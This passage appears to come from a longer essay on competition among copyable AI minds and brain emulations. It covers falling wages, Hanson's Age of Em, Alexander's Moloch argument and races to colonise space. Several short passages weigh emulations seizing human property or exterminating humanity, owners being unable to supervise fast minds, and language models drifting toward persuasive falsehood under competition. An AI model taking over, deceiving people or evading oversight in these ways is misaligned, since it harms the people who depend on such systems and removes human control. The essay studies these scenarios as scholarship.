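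The same gap in time could also produce a much larger advantage once AI systems do most of the research. If that cut each laboratory's doubling time from a year to a month when it reached the same stage, the advantage from a four-month lead would grow from a factor of 1.26 to a factor of 16, even though the second laboratory would still be only four months behind.

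## Malthusian competition among copyable minds

If no AI system outgrows the others and they don't merge, many owners will compete for the same work using minds they can copy. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people are poor again. Bostrom (2009) explains that Malthus turned out to be wrong because the economy grew faster and the population grew more slowly than he expected. When Bostrom wrote, the world's population was growing by just over 1 percent a year, and its economy had grown by about 3 percent a year for three decades.

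Copying could lead to Malthusian competition, in which the number of competitors grows until each earns only what it costs to keep it running. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years, but a copy of a trained digital mind can start work at once, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories can build computers. Several writers fear that this competition would use up the market's surplus and then erode the values that made the surplus worth having.

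### The fall in wages

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) considers brain emulations, or uploads. In one example, an uploaded contract lawyer doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. If someone offered to pay for a copy, she might agree as long as the copy's life would be worth living. It could be, even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own hardware, provided its wage covered the repayments and a minimum standard of living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so lawyers' wages would soon fall to near the lowest wage that any one capable upload would accept, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of her. Only a few uploads need to be willing for this to happen, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

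Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and the first copies earn $50 an hour. If the wage falls with the square root of their number, then with n times as many copies it is

w = 50/√n.

Another copy is worth making as long as it earns more than $1. Copying therefore stops when √n reaches 50, when there are 2,500 times as many copies as at the start. By then the wage has fallen by 98 percent, to $1, even though every worker is still as good at the job as before.

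The square root affects only how many copies there are. If the wage fell with the fourth root of their number instead, copying would continue until there were 6.25 million times as many, and the wage would still end at $1. Cheaper hardware doesn't help the copies either, because if the running cost fell to 50 cents, the wage would too.

### Who receives the surplus

Suppose each copy earns the value of the output added by the last copy. The owners of other inputs, such as land, energy sources and patents, receive the rest. The table gives the starting figures in dollars per hour for each copy.

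| Number of copies | Wage | Total output | Total wages | Owners of other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The copies' total wages have grown fiftyfold, but all of that money now pays for hardware and energy. The owners of the other inputs also receive 50 times as much, and they don't have those costs.

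If there is only enough hardware for 400 copies, the wage is $2.50 an hour, and the copies bid for computers until rent takes the whole wage. The hardware's owners then collect $1.50 an hour more than it costs them to supply each copy, or $600 an hour in total. If a law had instead limited the number of copies to 400 and given the permits to the copies themselves, each copy would have kept the $1.50.

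A family of copies with a skill that no one else had could keep wages up without a law. Its total income above running costs is highest at 625 copies, when each earns $2. Hanson expected some families to centralize their decisions about copying for this reason. Keeping wages up is much harder with rivals. If two equally skilled families each choose their number of copies, taking the other's as given, the wage is about $1.33. With five families, it is about $1.11.

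Hanson thought that nearly everyone could still gain, because total wealth would rise. In the example, a human worker who loses a $50 wage would be no worse off with only about 2 percent of an average worker's share in the other inputs. But some people own nothing, and tenants would face higher rents. A data centre might be able to pay 50 times as much as a tenant for the land under her flat. Hanson advised people to diversify before the transition, perhaps by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in a fund.

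If voters insisted on doing something about uploads, Hanson preferred a tax on copies to a ban. A tax of $1 an hour would stop the copying at 625 copies and raise $625 an hour for those who had lost their wages, but it would halve output. The copies would still keep only $1 an hour each. Per copy, he noted, this would be a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich.

### Poor minds and empty minds

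If wages fell to the cost of running a mind, minds would not necessarily lose leisure, consciousness or concern for others. A mind that earns only its running cost may still enjoy its work and love its friends. Most people who have ever lived were poor, and they still had rich inner lives. Minds would lose these things only if having them were a competitive disadvantage, some minds had less of them than others, and copies inherited the difference.

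Leisure most clearly meets these conditions. Suppose an upload takes 5 percent of its time off, and the time off doesn't make it more productive. It needs a wage of about $1.05 to cover its costs, so it can't support itself once there are 2,256 copies. This kind of selection can be very fast, because lenders would look for Hanson's "few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values" and pay to copy them.

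Hanson thought selection would favour lineages that earned the best long-term return on everything they spent, including what they spent on leisure, so he didn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible. They would still rest when resting earned back its cost. A lineage that made copies just because it liked having them would grow quickly at first but later lose out to lineages that invested more wisely. He thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change because it is deeply ingrained, but selection would still work against it, since a child would usually be a worse investment than another copy of an adult.

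In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers because they could feed more people from the same land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. This is good evidence that competition can make people poorer, but much weaker evidence that it can make them less conscious or less caring, because farmers kept their families, music and religion.

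Bostrom argued in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, that competition could cause deeper losses. In one of his scenarios, uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to specialized modules that do it better, until the economy is highly productive but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but no longer spend time on humour, art, play or love. People may have evolved to enjoy some of these activities because doing them advertises health and intelligence, but an employer who can test a mind directly doesn't need such signals.

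These scenarios require more technology than the fall in wages does. Hanson's uploads are copies of whole brains that nobody understands well enough to redesign, so the copies would be conscious too. He expected the upload era to end once people could merge minds or split off parts of them, and he declined to predict much beyond that point. Bostrom's first scenario also depends on consciousness using resources that an unconscious system could save, and nobody knows whether it does. If consciousness simply consists in certain kinds of useful thinking, competition would not favor removing it.

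Concern for others is often profitable, since a seller who cheats may lose customers. That concern is most at risk when the buyer can't detect the cheating or the victim isn't a customer. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* points to an experimental paper by Batu El and James Zou (2025), whose subtitle describes "emergent misalignment" when language models compete for audiences. Competition for sales, votes and clicks rewards whatever is most persuasive, which isn't always the truth. Where buyers can check what they are told, the same competition could favour honesty.

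### Alexander's traps

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) extended the argument to competition of every kind. In what Alexander calls a multipolar trap, competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse die out. Eventually everyone left has made the sacrifice, so nobody is ahead and everyone is worse off than before.

Alexander named four things that have kept such traps from ruining everything: spare resources, physical limits, competition to give people what they want, and coordination. Copyable minds could weaken at least the first three. They can multiply until no resources are spare. An employer has to let a person sleep, but it could replace a tired upload with a rested copy. And if AI systems became the main customers, firms would compete to give them what they want rather than people. Alexander thought an authoritarian society that tried to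 isolate itself would probably lose to unrestrained foreign competitors. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", a singleton strong enough to end the competition and optimize for human values.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and that niceness might win if they were only 95 percent selfish. Whether such a small change matters depends on how large the harm to others is compared with the selfish person's gain. In the earlier lake example, a person who catches 10 extra tonnes reduces the other nine's catch by a total of 11.25 tonnes next season. If he counts their losses at a twentieth of his own, he is still far better off overfishing. That much concern would stop him only if the harm to others were about 20 times his gain. The same concern could do more to win support for a rule that binds everybody, because backing the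 rule requires a much smaller sacrifice than holding back alone.

Alexander's argument covers two situations that need different remedies. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so both have a reason to sign a treaty. But an upload that doesn't want leisure loses nothing when competition eliminates leisure, so it has no reason to sign an agreement protecting leisure unless somebody pays or threatens it.

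### Owners, savers and fixed goals

The upload that takes time off fails because it lives on its wage, whereas an owner who lives on rent doesn't have to match the lowest wage anyone will accept. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn a 10 percent return each year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a twentieth of the return on poetry and reinvests the rest. The saver is about 1.6 times as rich as the spender after a century and about 95 times as rich after a thousand years. The spender then holds about 1 percent of their combined wealth, even though the spender's wealth has grown by 9.5 percent every year. If growth stops because nearly everything of value is land or energy, an owner who spends the rent and never sells keeps the same share indefinitely.

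This reply answers much of the argument, but it depends on owning something that stays scarce. Computers wear out and patents expire. The reply also fails if the saver can take the poet's land by force or vote for a tax the poet can't pay.

Someone with unusual values could also save as much as anyone else and spend later. Assadi traces this idea to a 2012 post by Carl Shulman and says Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, later developed it. An agent that wants to fill the world with happy minds and one that only wants to expand could follow the same strategy until it was safe to do something else. Competition would then favor patient agents, whatever their ultimate aims.

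Patient agents may find it hard to know when they can safely stop waiting. If a rival can always attack whoever starts spending, they may wait forever, and their world would look much like one without their values. Waiting is also harder for some values than for others. An agent that cares about suffering would count a thousand years of running a business on suffering workers as a loss. If consciousness used extra resources, a patient mind might have to switch it off and trust an unconscious system to switch it back on. Most workers couldn't adopt the strategy, because a wage equal to their running costs leaves nothing to save.

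AI systems might instead keep their goals fixed. They don't have to age or die, they can store their goals with error correction, and they can return to an earlier version if their goals drift. Assadi regards this as one of the main ways a civilization could keep its values. But fixed goals prevent change only within a lineage. If 99 lineages are devoted to poetry and one to growth, the one devoted to growth can still displace the others without anyone's goals changing. Selection could then act only on the original goals, so it couldn't keep producing new and more ruthless ones. The result would depend heavily on whether any of the original lineages was ruthless.

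Selection also takes time. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks probably hurts their economies. These countries survive partly because technology changes too quickly for any one set of practices to spread worldwide. That protection may end if technology stops improving, and it would be weak against minds that can copy themselves faster than the world changes.

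### What could stop the competition

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. It needn't be a bad one. Three conditions could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If it would be inevitable without any of them, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

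If each term is 50 percent, the result is 12.5 percent. Equal terms would have to be about 21 percent or less to bring it below 1 percent, so anyone who dismisses the possibility must be quite confident in these safeguards. The estimate must also be reduced to account for the chance that humanity dies out or AI seizes power first. The inequality fails if something else could stop the competition. Owners who live on secure rents seem to be such an exception, though arguably only a government or a good defence makes their property secure.

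A world government would be a singleton if nobody could overthrow it. It could limit copying, or tax the most competitive lineages to support others. It would also have to last, since even a million years is a tiny fraction of the time Earth could support life. It might also become a tyranny, with no outside world to compare it with.

The fishers of Alanya in Turkey show how coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the water into fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers policed the system themselves. AI powers might support similar agreements by putting large deposits in escrow, which they would lose if they cheated.

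But copies are easier to hide than fishing boats. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers had to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked honest but wasn't. The winning program changed how many bytes it compared, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could use this trick to get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. A program that counted a rival's uploads could contain a similar trick.

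Paying for the agreement would also be difficult. Many owners might each be willing to give a little to keep art or conscious life in the world, but each would prefer the others to pay. In a stylized example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people each get a benefit of 1 if they spend their money on something only they value, and 1,000 if they all fund something everyone values. This is a strong reason for owners to make a deal, but it doesn't give a lineage that values only its own growth a reason to join.

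A treaty that only capped the number of copies would be too narrow to be a singleton, as would a treaty that banned one weapon. But the signatories would look for other ways to get ahead, such as cutting leisure or redesigning minds, and the treaty would have to expand to cover each one. If it ended up deciding which minds may exist and how they may live, and no member could break it, it would be a singleton.

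Strong defence is the only one of the three conditions that several separate powers could clearly meet without forming a singleton. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them until ocean navigation improved. Future powers would need some other barrier to invasion. In the wage example, a country that stops at 625 copies produces half as much as an otherwise identical neighbour with 2,500. It can keep its limit only if it can hold off an attacker with twice its output, and it would need an even stronger defence if the neighbour spent its extra output on weapons.

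## Hanson's economy of competing brain emulations

In 1994, Hanson argued that copying would push uploads' wages down to the cost of running them. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the society of brain emulations, or "ems", that might follow, including its plumbing and swear words. It is the most detailed account yet of a market order among artificial minds.

Hanson assumes that ems have become cheap, then applies standard physics, economics and social science to one topic after another. When these don't settle a question, he picks the most likely answer or the one that is simplest to work with. He calls the result a baseline from which others can work out variations. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if the key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall.

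As in his 1994 essay, Hanson assumes that engineers can copy brains, change their speed and make small adjustments, but can't redesign them. He also assumes competitive markets and light regulation, and treats strong global governance only as a variation on his main scenario. The book therefore describes what a market order among ems would be like, but gives much less reason to think one would arise.

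### Clans and short-lived copies

All the copies of one person form a clan. An employer can have as many copies of the best worker as it will pay for, so Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, puts the number of people scanned at a few hundred to a thousand. These people would be about as able and driven as Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. Hanson thinks that once 1,000 people have become ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

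Clans would do much of what families, unions and insurers do now. They would negotiate wages, raise money, advise members on careers and marriage, and answer in court for what members do. A clan is looser than Shulman's superorganism because its members work for many firms and have lives of their own.

Most ems at any moment would be "spurs", copies that split off to do one task and then end or retire. An ordinary em might work 12 hours of each day it experiences, so it uses half its hardware time for sleep and leisure. A spur only works, and Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. But whatever a spur learns is usually lost when it ends.

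Human fatigue determines the length of the task given to a spur, a temporary copy of an emulation. Hanson cites research that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest. An hour of work therefore requires about six minutes of rest, and many spurs would last about an hour.

### Speed, cities and heat

Ems could run at anything from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion to speed, so an hour of experienced time would cost the same anywhere in that range. He expects the typical em to be a "kilo-em", which runs at about 1,000 times human speed and would experience 2.7 years in one ordinary day. A robot body that felt natural to it would be about two millimetres tall, though most ems would work in virtual offices.

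Fast minds have to live close together. A one-hour flight would feel like six weeks to a kilo-em. Light takes a twentieth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres, so a kilo-em would wait what felt like a tenth of a second for a reply from that distance, which Hanson takes as the limit for comfortable meetings.

Hanson therefore imagines a few tall, dense cities, with pipes filling about half their volume. The pipes might bring in icy slurry and carry out nearly boiling water. Ems would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, which favours cold coasts. He suggests the first such city might be in Norway. Auctions would replace much of city planning. A firm could bid for a package of space, power, cooling and network capacity, since each is useless to it without the others.

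Speed also complicates voting. For the price of one em running at a thousand times human speed, a clan could run a million copies at a thousandth of human speed, so a rule of one vote per em would let clans buy elections. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. But the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, so this would give each clan votes in proportion to its spending on hardware.

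### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, for two reasons. First, factories today take one to three months to produce machines equal in quantity and value to the ones they contain, and in an em economy they could produce workers just as quickly. Second, growth has sped up sharply before. In a talk on the book, Hanson said that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years since industrialization. If the next jump is as large as one of those, the doubling time will fall to between three weeks and three months.

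The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Hanson's friend and colleague, calls this the book's craziest claim. Even if ems arrive, he thinks one in a million is a generous estimate of the chance that the economy would double every month. He argues that zoning rules, limited natural resources or any job that ems do badly could hold growth back, and that faster growth runs into more such obstacles. In a short summary of his views, he says the economy will never double even in a year. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that the growth rate has already jumped more than fiftyfold twice, and that obstacles must have seemed just as solid before those jumps. He adds that the first city or nation to remove the obstacles might quickly dominate the world.

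Two earlier jumps are very few to extrapolate from, and factories that can copy themselves still need ore and land. But Caplan is far too confident in giving odds of one in a million, since he doesn't identify an obstacle that no government or firm could remove. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which Hanson still expects the economy to double every few months or faster, after a transition of about a decade.

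The growth rate affects finance more than wages. If investments double every month, a dollar due in a year is worth about a fortieth of a cent today, so nobody would build things to last. A cargo that spent a month at sea would have to sell for twice its original value to match an ordinary investment. If the economy doubled only once a year, wages would still fall to near running costs, but slow transport and durable buildings would make more sense.

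### One task from bid to deletion

Suppose a builder in an em city needs an engineer to check the plan for a pipe junction. The institutions here are Hanson's, but the prices are illustrative. Hardware, power and cooling cost $1 for each hour an em experiences.

The builder asks clans for bids. An engineer from the John clan can do the job in an hour, and his clan asks for $1.20. The Mary clan's engineer needs an hour and a quarter, so running her would cost $1.25 even if her clan made no profit, and the builder hires the John engineer. Where the copy runs also depends on price. The builder bids for hardware near its other engineers, together with the cooling and network capacity it needs, and outbids a firm that could work just as well on the edge of the city.

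Clans discourage members from competing with each other, so the clan, rather than price, decides which John does the work. It sends one who has trained on pipes. He splits off a copy, and both remember agreeing to the plan. The extra 20 cents goes to the clan, which paid for his training. This arrangement depends on loyalty, because another John could offer the builder the same work for $1.10. If enough Johns did that, the clan could no longer recover the cost of training.

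The copy checks the plan in an hour of his own time, or 3.6 seconds by an ordinary clock. A bonus wouldn't motivate him much, since he won't be around to spend it. He has to care about the original John, the clan or the work itself. He may also suspect that the job is a simulated test of his loyalty, which Hanson expects ems to consider whenever something unusual happens. If the junction leaks, the clan pays the damages, so it has reason to watch him.

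The builder would be wise to have a Mary inspect the result. Hanson thinks favouritism within clans would be a worse problem than family favouritism is now, and that ems would need strong rules against it. A clan can trust its engineer because of the loyalty between them, but that loyalty also makes it harder for outsiders to trust one John's opinion of another.

At the end of the hour, the copy can end or retire. Hanson expects most ems to see this as a question of whether they want to remember the task, not whether they should die. If investments double every month, about $1.05 would earn enough to run the copy at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. Funding this would nearly double the cost of the job, and the Johns would have lost it to the Marys. Retirement at a millionth of human speed would need only about a tenth of a cent, but the copy would then experience only about a minute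 over the next two years. The Johns could fund that retirement and stay competitive, but it is hard to see what the copy would gain from it.

Copies could also help rivals trust each other. Suppose John's clan wants to convince Mary's that it has a valuable design without revealing it. Each sends a copy into a sealed computer. Mary's copy studies the design and sends out one bit, yes or no, and then both copies end. The same method could have let the agent in the earlier case prove that it had a secret weapon, if both sides trusted the computer. Police could similarly use copies to search private records and report only crimes.

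### People who live on investments

Ordinary people couldn't compete for work in this economy, but at the start they would own all of it. Hanson expects them to live like retirees, their total wealth growing quickly while their share of the world's wealth falls. For example, if their investments doubled every 35 days and the economy doubled every 30, after two years their share would have fallen by about nine-tenths, but they would be nearly two million times as rich. Hanson expects the em era to last about two years and declines to predict much after that.

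Caplan doubts that people would survive that long. He says that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40 percent per ordinary year, because ems experience millennia in that time. That figure requires about 100 generations a year, but at 1,000 times human speed and 25 years to a generation, there would be 40, and the risk would be about 18 percent. Both figures depend on his guess of 0.5 percent and assume that each generation decides independently of earlier ones. Laws that had worked for a thousand subjective years might become safer with age, or ems might gradually lose their ties to people.

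Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" for humans. After Hanson and Caplan debated in October 2016, Caplan wrote that Hanson put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent, which is a large risk for a scenario in which humans are expected to retire comfortably.

### Docile workers

Caplan doesn't expect a violent end, because he thinks people would choose to copy docile workers. In a July 2016 post, he argued that most people would feel little sympathy for ems, so the law wouldn't protect them. He also argued that employers usually treat workers well partly because they can't tell how much each could achieve. With ems, they could test a few dozen copies under extreme threats, see what was possible, and demand it from every copy. He added that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant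 ones because owners needn't spend resources on frightening them.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson replies that the first scans would destroy the original brain, so they would depend on volunteers, who would expect decent treatment. He also argues that total control over workers suits simple jobs, such as rowing a galley, but hurts motivation in complex ones. Low wages leave little to gain from owning a worker. In the pipe junction example, an owner who enslaved John could take at most 20 cents an hour and would have to pay for guards out of that.

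Hanson and Caplan disagree mainly about whether threats would make John work faster, since an owner could gain more if they did. Hanson cites research on motivation in which threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan objects that the workers in that research were free to quit, and points to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. His objection is fair, but his example is a single project that also had stolen American designs. History doesn't settle the matter either. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, says that some statements in Hanson's review of the subject are wrong and others are open to dispute.

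Human owners would also find it difficult to supervise ems. In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey noted that an owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. The fastest managers could go unsupervised for millennia. Owners would have to rely on other ems to supervise, and those ems might sympathize with the workers.

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book to see how much depended on docility. Caplan judged it 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson went through Caplan's verdicts and counted 12 disagreements in 19 usable claims. Six of the 12 arose only because Caplan expected ems to be "robot-like", with no friendships or preferences of their own. Five pages are a small sample, but they suggest that much of the book's economics would survive even if Hanson is wrong about what ems are like.

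### An economy that serves nobody

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's account of how an em economy would work, but he worries about what purpose it would serve. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, its inventor and then its chief executive with software. Banks run by software replace the shareholders, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but nobody wants anything it makes. Alexander takes this "Ascended Economy" from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land and considers ems an early step toward it.

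Employers could next make small adjustments to ems' minds. They could give workers the equivalent of a permanent stimulant, without the bodily side effects. They could also control the brain's reward centres directly, so that an em felt pleasure only when it worked. Alexander thinks this would be worse than slavery, because the worker would no longer want anything else.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that much of what Alexander expects competition to remove is useful. Breaks improve work even when workers are motivated. A wandering mind notices problems that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people work together. Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who wrote long essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubts that drugs would make Alexander more productive, and thinks an em economy would have demand for many copies of him much as he is.

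This argument is convincing for the early em era, when nobody can redesign a brain, but Hanson offers no assurance about later periods. The argument also doesn't quite address the worry that the em economy might only sustain itself. Competition might preserve daydreaming because it helps ems design better cooling pipes, but those pipes might only cool more ems who design pipes. When a reader asked what ems would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling.

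If ems are conscious and glad to be alive, as Hanson expects, an economy that mainly makes computers to run them is not pointless. Most farmers in history grew food mainly to feed farmers, and their lives were still worth something to them. Caplan doesn't think ems would be conscious. In his view, the economy would be worthwhile only for what it gave its human owners, who would keep all the wealth because ems would own nothing.

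### Whether emulations arrive first

Hanson expected ems within roughly a century, when other AI would be less than halfway to human ability. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. He also told Gizmodo that people still pay far more to rent human workers than to rent machines, so machines evidently can't yet do most of what people do.

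Alexander objected that Hanson had ignored surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and had not asked neuroscientists how soon anyone could emulate a brain. He added that inventors rarely succeed by copying biology. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. The writer Calum Chace called Hanson's view of AI dogmatic. Hanson answered in *Chace on Age of Em* that expecting brain emulations first is no more dogmatic than expecting AI first.

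Events have supported Hanson's critics. Language models now write software and do a good deal of office work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. Ems may still arrive, but they would probably enter an economy that already had capable AI workers, in which case Hanson's forecast of high demand for em labour would fail.

### What carries over to other AI systems

Parts of the book need only minds that are cheap to copy. Others need those minds to be human.

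| Result in the book | What it depends on | For other AI systems that can be copied |
|---|---|---|
| Pay falls to near running cost | Cheap copies and competing suppliers | Likely, though owners may collect the pay |
| One trained worker fills a whole occupation | Exact copying | Yes |
| Growth speeds up greatly | Factories that can make workers | Yes, with the same doubts about obstacles |
| Dense cities | Fast minds that need quick replies | Only where systems interact constantly |
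| Tasks last about an hour | Human fatigue | No |
| About 1,000 clans | Differences between people, and brains nobody can redesign | The number could be very different |
| Members trust their clan | How people feel about their own copies | Depends on training |
| Ems leave human retirees alone | Shared laws, social ties, and ems who will retire too | Less likely if AI systems never retire |

Whether the result is a market depends most on the clans. Hanson arrives at about 1,000 large suppliers of labour because people differ and nobody can combine the best parts of several brains. AI developers can retrain a model or build a new one, so they don't face that limit. A single model might become the best at nearly everything, or cheap specialized training might produce many thousands of specialists.

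Copies of an AI might also feel no loyalty to each other. They would then need contracts or an owner's instructions to do what the Johns do out of trust. If a company owned them all, they would count as one party in the market, and the company would make the bids and keep the 20 cents.

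## The interstellar race for the cosmic commons

An economy of ems, or of any other AI workers that doubled as fast, would soon run short of new resources on Earth. More are available in space, where nobody owns them yet. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens if whoever reaches them first can keep them. Hanson wanted to bring economics to the search for alien civilizations, but Bostrom soon used the model to argue that many independent powers would waste resources they could have shared.

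### Seeds and survivors

In the model, a seed is a spacecraft that carries whatever it needs to start a colony. It lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and the colony grows by using the resources there. Later the colony uses what it has built up to make new seeds, which fly to other stars. Most seeds fail on the way, and the first to land at an empty star gets it.

The number of new colonies that one colony can expect to found, as long as its surviving seeds find empty stars, is

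G = R / (C·A).

R is the amount of resources the colony has left for seeds after building its launcher, C is the amount each seed takes, and A is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the trip. With 10 million units left and seeds that take 5 units each, a colony can launch 2 million. If one in a million survives, G is 2.

Hanson showed that colonies at the leading edge must each found an average of one surviving colony (G = 1), even though they have plenty of empty stars ahead of them. If G were below 1, the lineage would die out. If it were 2, a colony could give up one of the two survivors in exchange for speed.

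Suppose each generation covers 100 light-years, with 300 years of growth followed by a 200-year flight at half the speed of light, so the frontier advances at a fifth of the speed of light. If a colony's resources double in the last ten years before launch, a colony that leaves ten years early can launch only half as many seeds, but it still expects one to survive. Its descendants take 490 years per generation instead of 500, which puts them about 400 light-years ahead after 100,000 years. The slower lineage has far more members, but it's no longer at the frontier. Colonies can keep giving up expected survivors for speed until G falls to 1, so the frontier moves at the highest average speed at which colonies can just replace themselves.

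Colonies there grow enormously and lose nearly everything they launch. Those that spend resources on art or comfort fall behind. This is the selection described earlier for copyable minds, except that it favors speed instead of low running costs. It requires colonists who have different preferences, are free to act on them, and pass them on for many generations.

### What a hardier seed is worth

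If the danger is the same in every light-year, a seed's chances of survival multiply along the route, so if one plain seed in a million survives a trip, one in a thousand survives half of it. A seed that is twice as hardy faces half the danger per light-year, so its chance of surviving the whole trip is also one in a thousand. The colony then needs to launch only a thousand hardy seeds instead of a million plain ones, and it will spend up to a thousand times as much on each.

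Doubling the hardiness again cuts the number of seeds to about 32, each worth up to about 32,000 plain ones. Each doubling replaces A with its square root. Colonies at the frontier would therefore devote enormous resources to better shielding, which is one way a race could use up what a traveller who wasn't racing would save.

### Late departures and leftover resources

Some of the paper's other results seem at odds with its title. For example, colonists leave a star only when growth there is slowing down. Waiting lets a colony send more seeds and so aim further. If danger is constant along the route, each 1 percent increase in the number of seeds adds the same distance. As long as growth is speeding up, waiting next year will add more distance than waiting this year did, so a colony that was right to wait this year should wait again.

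Hanson inferred that colonists with frontier values would not leave our solar system until the economy's long trend toward faster growth had reversed. The inference is tentative, because his model assumes that technology has stopped changing, and he thought a model of the start of colonization would need to include technological change. But if he is right, there may be a period when people can build starships but have good reason not to launch them.

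The race may also leave most resources unused. Colonists in a hurry want resources that support fast growth, and collecting most of a star's light or mining its mass may take too long. Hanson compared the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. He thought a wave of colonists might already have passed through our region. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 percent of each star's light, which is consistent either with colonists having passed through quickly or with none having come.

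Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter, describes a livelier aftermath. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, and those few could develop their own star and then resettle the empty ones nearby. Hanson assumed that attacking even a moderately developed star would take more resources than the attacker could gain. The colonists who stayed would then keep what they held, and the region's long-run character would depend on what they happened to want. Others have relied heavily on this model, but Hanson claimed only a 5 percent or greater chance that its assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

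Neither work estimates what share of resources the race destroys. The model is consistent with a race that uses up nearly everything of value and with one that uses up less than a millionth.

### Bostrom's argument for a singleton

In a November 1998 online message, Bostrom wrote that Hanson's race was incompatible with a singleton because it would be globally wasteful. He was still looking for a good definition of "singleton", and he thought it had more to do with global efficiency than with having a single mind.

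*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) treats this competition as a reason to create a singleton. It distinguishes two ways to lose to a more efficient competitor. The loser's property may pass to the winner, or the loser may keep its property while its share of the total shrinks toward zero. Perfect enforcement of existing property rights prevents only the first. Most of the universe has no owner, so agents who care only about expansion could respect everyone's property rights and still take almost all of it.

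A single country could protect leisure or conscious life within its borders by taxing whatever displaces them. But if the tax slowed its expansion, its neighbours would reach the stars first, and selection would act on countries instead of individuals. Countries that expected this might give up such policies long before anyone launched a seed. A singleton has no neighbours, so it could spend as much as it liked on things that don't speed up expansion. In the 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that Hanson's model predicts colonists would burn up the commons if there were no singleton.

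The model assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled stars, which isn't the same as assuming that there are several powers. It also includes no trade in stars, since nobody has one to sell until they have settled it. Its colonists are in the same position as the ten people on the lake, where a fish belongs to whoever catches it. Someone with a secure title to a star 1,000 light-years away could take her time getting there, or sell the star to somebody with a better use for it.

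A simple contest shows how much enforceable ownership can be worth. Two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second of equal value. They can turn what they own into seeds, fuel and escorts, and each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each spends half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and end up with three quarters of a galaxy each, whereas agreeing to the same split without a contest would have left each with a whole one. With ten equal powers, the contest consumes 90 percent of the first galaxy. An enforceable border would prevent this loss even if the powers still wanted completely different things.

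Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger against open access than against a market order. Whether that helps the case for a market order depends on how many resources the race would use up and whether anyone can enforce borders between stars.

### How much a race would burn

Extra effort spent on speed soon stops winning extra territory, contrary to the contest model's assumption that more effort always wins more. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and gets a seed to a star 1,000 light-years away only nine years sooner. Going to 99.99 percent takes over three times as much energy again and saves less than a year.

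Nine years could still decide who gets the star, but the launch energy is small compared with a star's output. In about 1.4 seconds, the sun gives off enough energy to bring a million one-tonne seeds to 99 percent of the speed of light. If launch losses and fuel for braking raised the requirement a millionfold, it would still be about 17 days of the sun's output, and the sun will shine for billions of years. On these figures, a race for speed alone seems unlikely to use much of the available energy.

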